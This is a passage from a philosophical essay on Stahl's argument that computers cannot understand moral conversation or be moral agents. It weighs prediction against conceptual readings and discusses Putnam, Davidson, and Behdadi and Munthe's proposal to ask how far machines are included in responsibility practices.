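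| 2. Information is data with meaning. | A decision about a word, which Stahl takes from textbooks. | No observation. A critic could show that another definition is more useful, or that Stahl does not keep to this one. |
| 3. Rules applied to data do not yield the meaning of a situation. | A prediction, if it means that no program will reliably pick out the relevant facts. Conceptual, if it means that picking them out is not yet grasping what they mean. | Against the prediction, a program that succeeds in new and varied cases. Against the conceptual claim, an argument that responding correctly to meaning is all there is to grasping it. |
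| 4. An agent grasps meaning by being in the situation, with a body, emotions, the ability to learn and a shared life. | Conceptual, or a necessity that research would have to discover. | A coherent description of a being that understands without one of these things, or evidence that it plays no part in producing understanding. |
| 5. Present computers lack this. | Empirical. | A machine that has all of it. |

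Observation alone may not settle premise 5, because premise 4 does not say precisely what sharing a life involves. If a robot lived with a family for ten years, helped with the cooking and remembered everyone's birthdays, observers could record all this and still disagree about whether it shared the family's life.

Premise 4 is also the hardest to classify. It is empirical and largely true as a description of how humans come to understand one another. But Stahl needs it to rule out every other way of coming to understand, and no amount of evidence about children can do that on its own.

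### The dilemma

If Stahl's argument is a prediction, the results of 2024 to 2026 count heavily against it, at least for short written exchanges. They count less against a prediction about long conversations or live situations, where researchers have tested machines less or found that they perform worse.

If the argument is conceptual, none of these results can refute it, because passing another test would not show that a machine understands. But the argument then needs a defence that does not rely on the failures of machines. It also cannot be used to predict those failures, since the claim that a machine without a shared life cannot understand does not imply that it will make any particular mistake about a promise or about an old lady on a pavement.

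Stahl wanted his argument to support both an empirical claim and a conceptual one, because he expected computers to fail the test as a result of their lack of understanding. He assumed that a computer can pass only if it understands moral conversation, and that this understanding requires sharing a life with others.

These assumptions support his prediction only if "understands" means the same thing in both. If it means *using* meaning, the first assumption is plausible, but language models are strong evidence against the second. If it means *grasping* meaning, in a sense that goes beyond correct responses, the second assumption may be true, but there is little reason to believe the first. The argument seems convincing if we take "understands" to mean using meaning in the first assumption and grasping it in the second.

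This was an understandable mistake in 2004. Every known being that could hold a sensible conversation about forgiveness also lived among others and had something to forgive. There was little reason to ask which sense of "understands" was meant until machines could hold such a conversation without obviously living that kind of life.

Stahl's best reply is to give up the prediction and keep the rest. He can combine a conceptual condition with an empirical finding. A genuine banknote must come from the central bank, so one printed in a garage isn't genuine. Similarly, he can say that grasping meaning takes a shared life, that present machines have none, and that they therefore do not grasp meaning. This also explains why he could offer a general account of understanding while limiting his verdict to the computers of his day, since a future machine might meet the same condition.

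On this version, everything depends on the condition, and Putnam's paper suggests a way to test it. The philosopher Paul Ziff had argued that a robot cannot be conscious because it is not alive. If we open up what looks like a flower and find gears and wheels, we say "what a clever mechanism", not "what an unusual plant". Putnam answered that readers of science fiction easily imagine a robot thinking or falling in love. If Ziff's conclusion followed from the meaning of "alive", nobody could imagine this, just as nobody can imagine a married bachelor.

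People have also told stories for centuries about angels who have no bodies but deliver messages and keep their word. These stories may be false, but they don't seem self-contradictory, as a story about a married bachelor would. So having a body is probably not part of what "understand" *means*, though research might still show that understanding depends on having one.

A history among other people is a more promising condition for meaning. The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and turning a dead tree, by chance, into an exact physical copy of him. He denied that the copy would mean anything by its words, since it had never learned them from anyone. Many people find this hard to believe, because the copy could discuss Davidson's work with his friends. If Davidson is right, a conversation can be flawless and still lack meaning for one of the speakers.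 However, the copy has no history of learning, whereas a language model has learned its words from what people wrote. Stahl would have to explain why that history is the wrong kind.

### What engineers could achieve

The readings have different consequences for the moral agency of machines:

| If Stahl's claim is | Could engineering produce a moral agent? | What evidence would matter? | Who settles it? |
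|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction | Yes, by making machines that do well enough. | Performance in new and difficult cases. | Researchers who test machines. |
| A claim about a concept | Only by making machines that meet the condition. Better answers alone would not help. | Examples that show what the concept requires, and facts about whether a machine meets it. | Anyone who can use the concept and give reasons, and researchers for the facts. |
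| A discovered necessity | Only by reproducing whatever produces understanding in people. | Research on brains, bodies and learning. | Scientists, unless the case turns out like jade. |
| A decision | Not by itself. It could give people reasons to accept a machine. | The likely effects of accepting or refusing it. | The community, through its laws and habits. |

More than one row may apply, because moral agency has several parts. Tests can show whether a machine recognises that a patient has refused treatment, but not whether recognising this is enough to make the machine answerable for ignoring it. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma treats accountability as part of the concept of a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders call artificial agents accountable, but they mean only that such agents can be the source of good or evil, not that anyone can blame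 them. Two people could therefore agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent.

Answerability also depends partly on decisions. Lawmakers chose ten as the age of criminal responsibility in England and fourteen in Germany. But choosing three would be a mistake, because three-year-olds cannot follow a trial or foresee many of the consequences of their actions. A decision to hold machines answerable could likewise be criticized on the facts. A law making a program answerable would achieve little if the program could neither learn from a penalty nor explain what it had done.

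### Asking how to treat machines

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe, philosophers at the University of Gothenburg, would rather change the question. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020) reviews the debate between what they call the standard view, on which moral agency requires inner states such as beliefs and consciousness, and the functionalist view, on which only a system's behavior matters. They suspect the two sides often mean different things by "moral agent" and so disagree less than they suppose.

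They also doubt that the dispute makes much practical difference. We judge whether other people have the required inner states by what we can observe. Someone who holds the standard view could therefore look for the same signs in a machine and treat it as if it had the states. In practice, she might treat the machine just as a functionalist would.

Behdadi and Munthe propose that we ask how far, and in what ways, to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible. They think this question should replace the question of what makes something a moral agent, and that we could address it without using the term "moral agent". For the hospital's program, the questions might be whether it may discharge patients without a doctor, whether it must give reasons that a patient can challenge, and who apologises when it is wrong. The answers would depend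 on how valuable the program's work is, whom it might harm, and how its presence changes the way staff treat one another.

Behdadi and Munthe mention several ways of including a machine. Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, proposes that humans and machines could share responsibility for what they do together. John Sullins compares machines to dogs that people train for particular tasks. For very advanced machines, Behdadi and Munthe think a better comparison may be a child, who takes on more responsibility as she grows up.

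This is a good proposal for hospitals and legislators, who have to make decisions before philosophers agree about meaning. It differs from Putnam's, which was about how we should speak about robots, because a hospital can give a program a role without deciding what to call it.

But the question of whether the program understands returns in a narrower form if the inquiry considers blaming the program as well as withdrawing it. On some theories, blame is fair only if the wrongdoer deserves it, and whether the program could deserve it may depend on whether it understood what it was doing. Behdadi and Munthe accept that such features can still be relevant, but one now has to say why understanding matters for a particular practice. It may matter a great deal for blame and hardly at all for checking prescriptions, where it is enough that the program gets them right.

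Behdadi and Munthe also identify what they call a demarcation problem. Any rule that keeps machines out of a practice may also exclude some human beings who belong in it, and loosening the rule to include all those people may let machines in as well. Requiring moral agents to have felt physical pain, for instance, would exclude people born without that ability, while requiring only sensible answers to moral questions would admit many chatbots. Behdadi and Munthe are not sure how serious this problem is. It still challenges Stahl's list of conditions, because each condition has to be checked for whether it wrongly excludes people or admits machines.

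### Do critics keep raising the bar?

People who work on artificial intelligence often complain that critics change their requirements whenever a machine succeeds. Before computers could beat the best chess players, some people said that chess took real intelligence. After Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many said that it had only been calculating. Now that machines can manage moral conversation, a critic could similarly say that it never took any understanding.

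Quine's account explains why this is always possible. Someone who holds that machines do not understand can keep that claim whatever the results, if she is willing to change her other beliefs about what understanding involves. Such a change can be honest. Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, which taught people that chess can be played very well without the general intelligence they had associated with it. Similarly, doctors who find that a blood test gives many false positives are right to look for a better one.

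To judge whether a new requirement is fair, it helps to ask whether the critic stated it before the machine succeeded and whether she would apply it to people. Someone who says that a model does not understand because its answers are not always consistent would have to say the same about most people.

Stahl does fairly well on the first check. He wrote in 2004 that passing the test would not end the debate, and he raised the possibility of "a more general" test for which a machine might need emotions and equality with human beings. He did not invent these requirements to escape the later results. But he never said how the more general test would work or what would count as passing, so nobody can tell whether a machine is getting closer to passing it.

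Stahl's critics can also lower the standard for understanding. His test bypasses the question of what understanding is, so someone who cites a machine's success in it as proof of understanding claims more than the test was meant to show. People who once defended machines by saying that conversation was only a first step also claim too much if they now treat it as the final one.

It is fair to accuse critics of changing their standard when they cite machines' failures for years as evidence that machines lack understanding and then, once machines succeed, say that performance was never relevant. If performance was irrelevant, the earlier failures weren't evidence either. Anyone who says that a machine does not grasp what a promise is should be able to say what the machine would have to do to change her mind. If nothing it did could change her mind, she is making a claim about the concept of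 understanding and has to defend it by argument.
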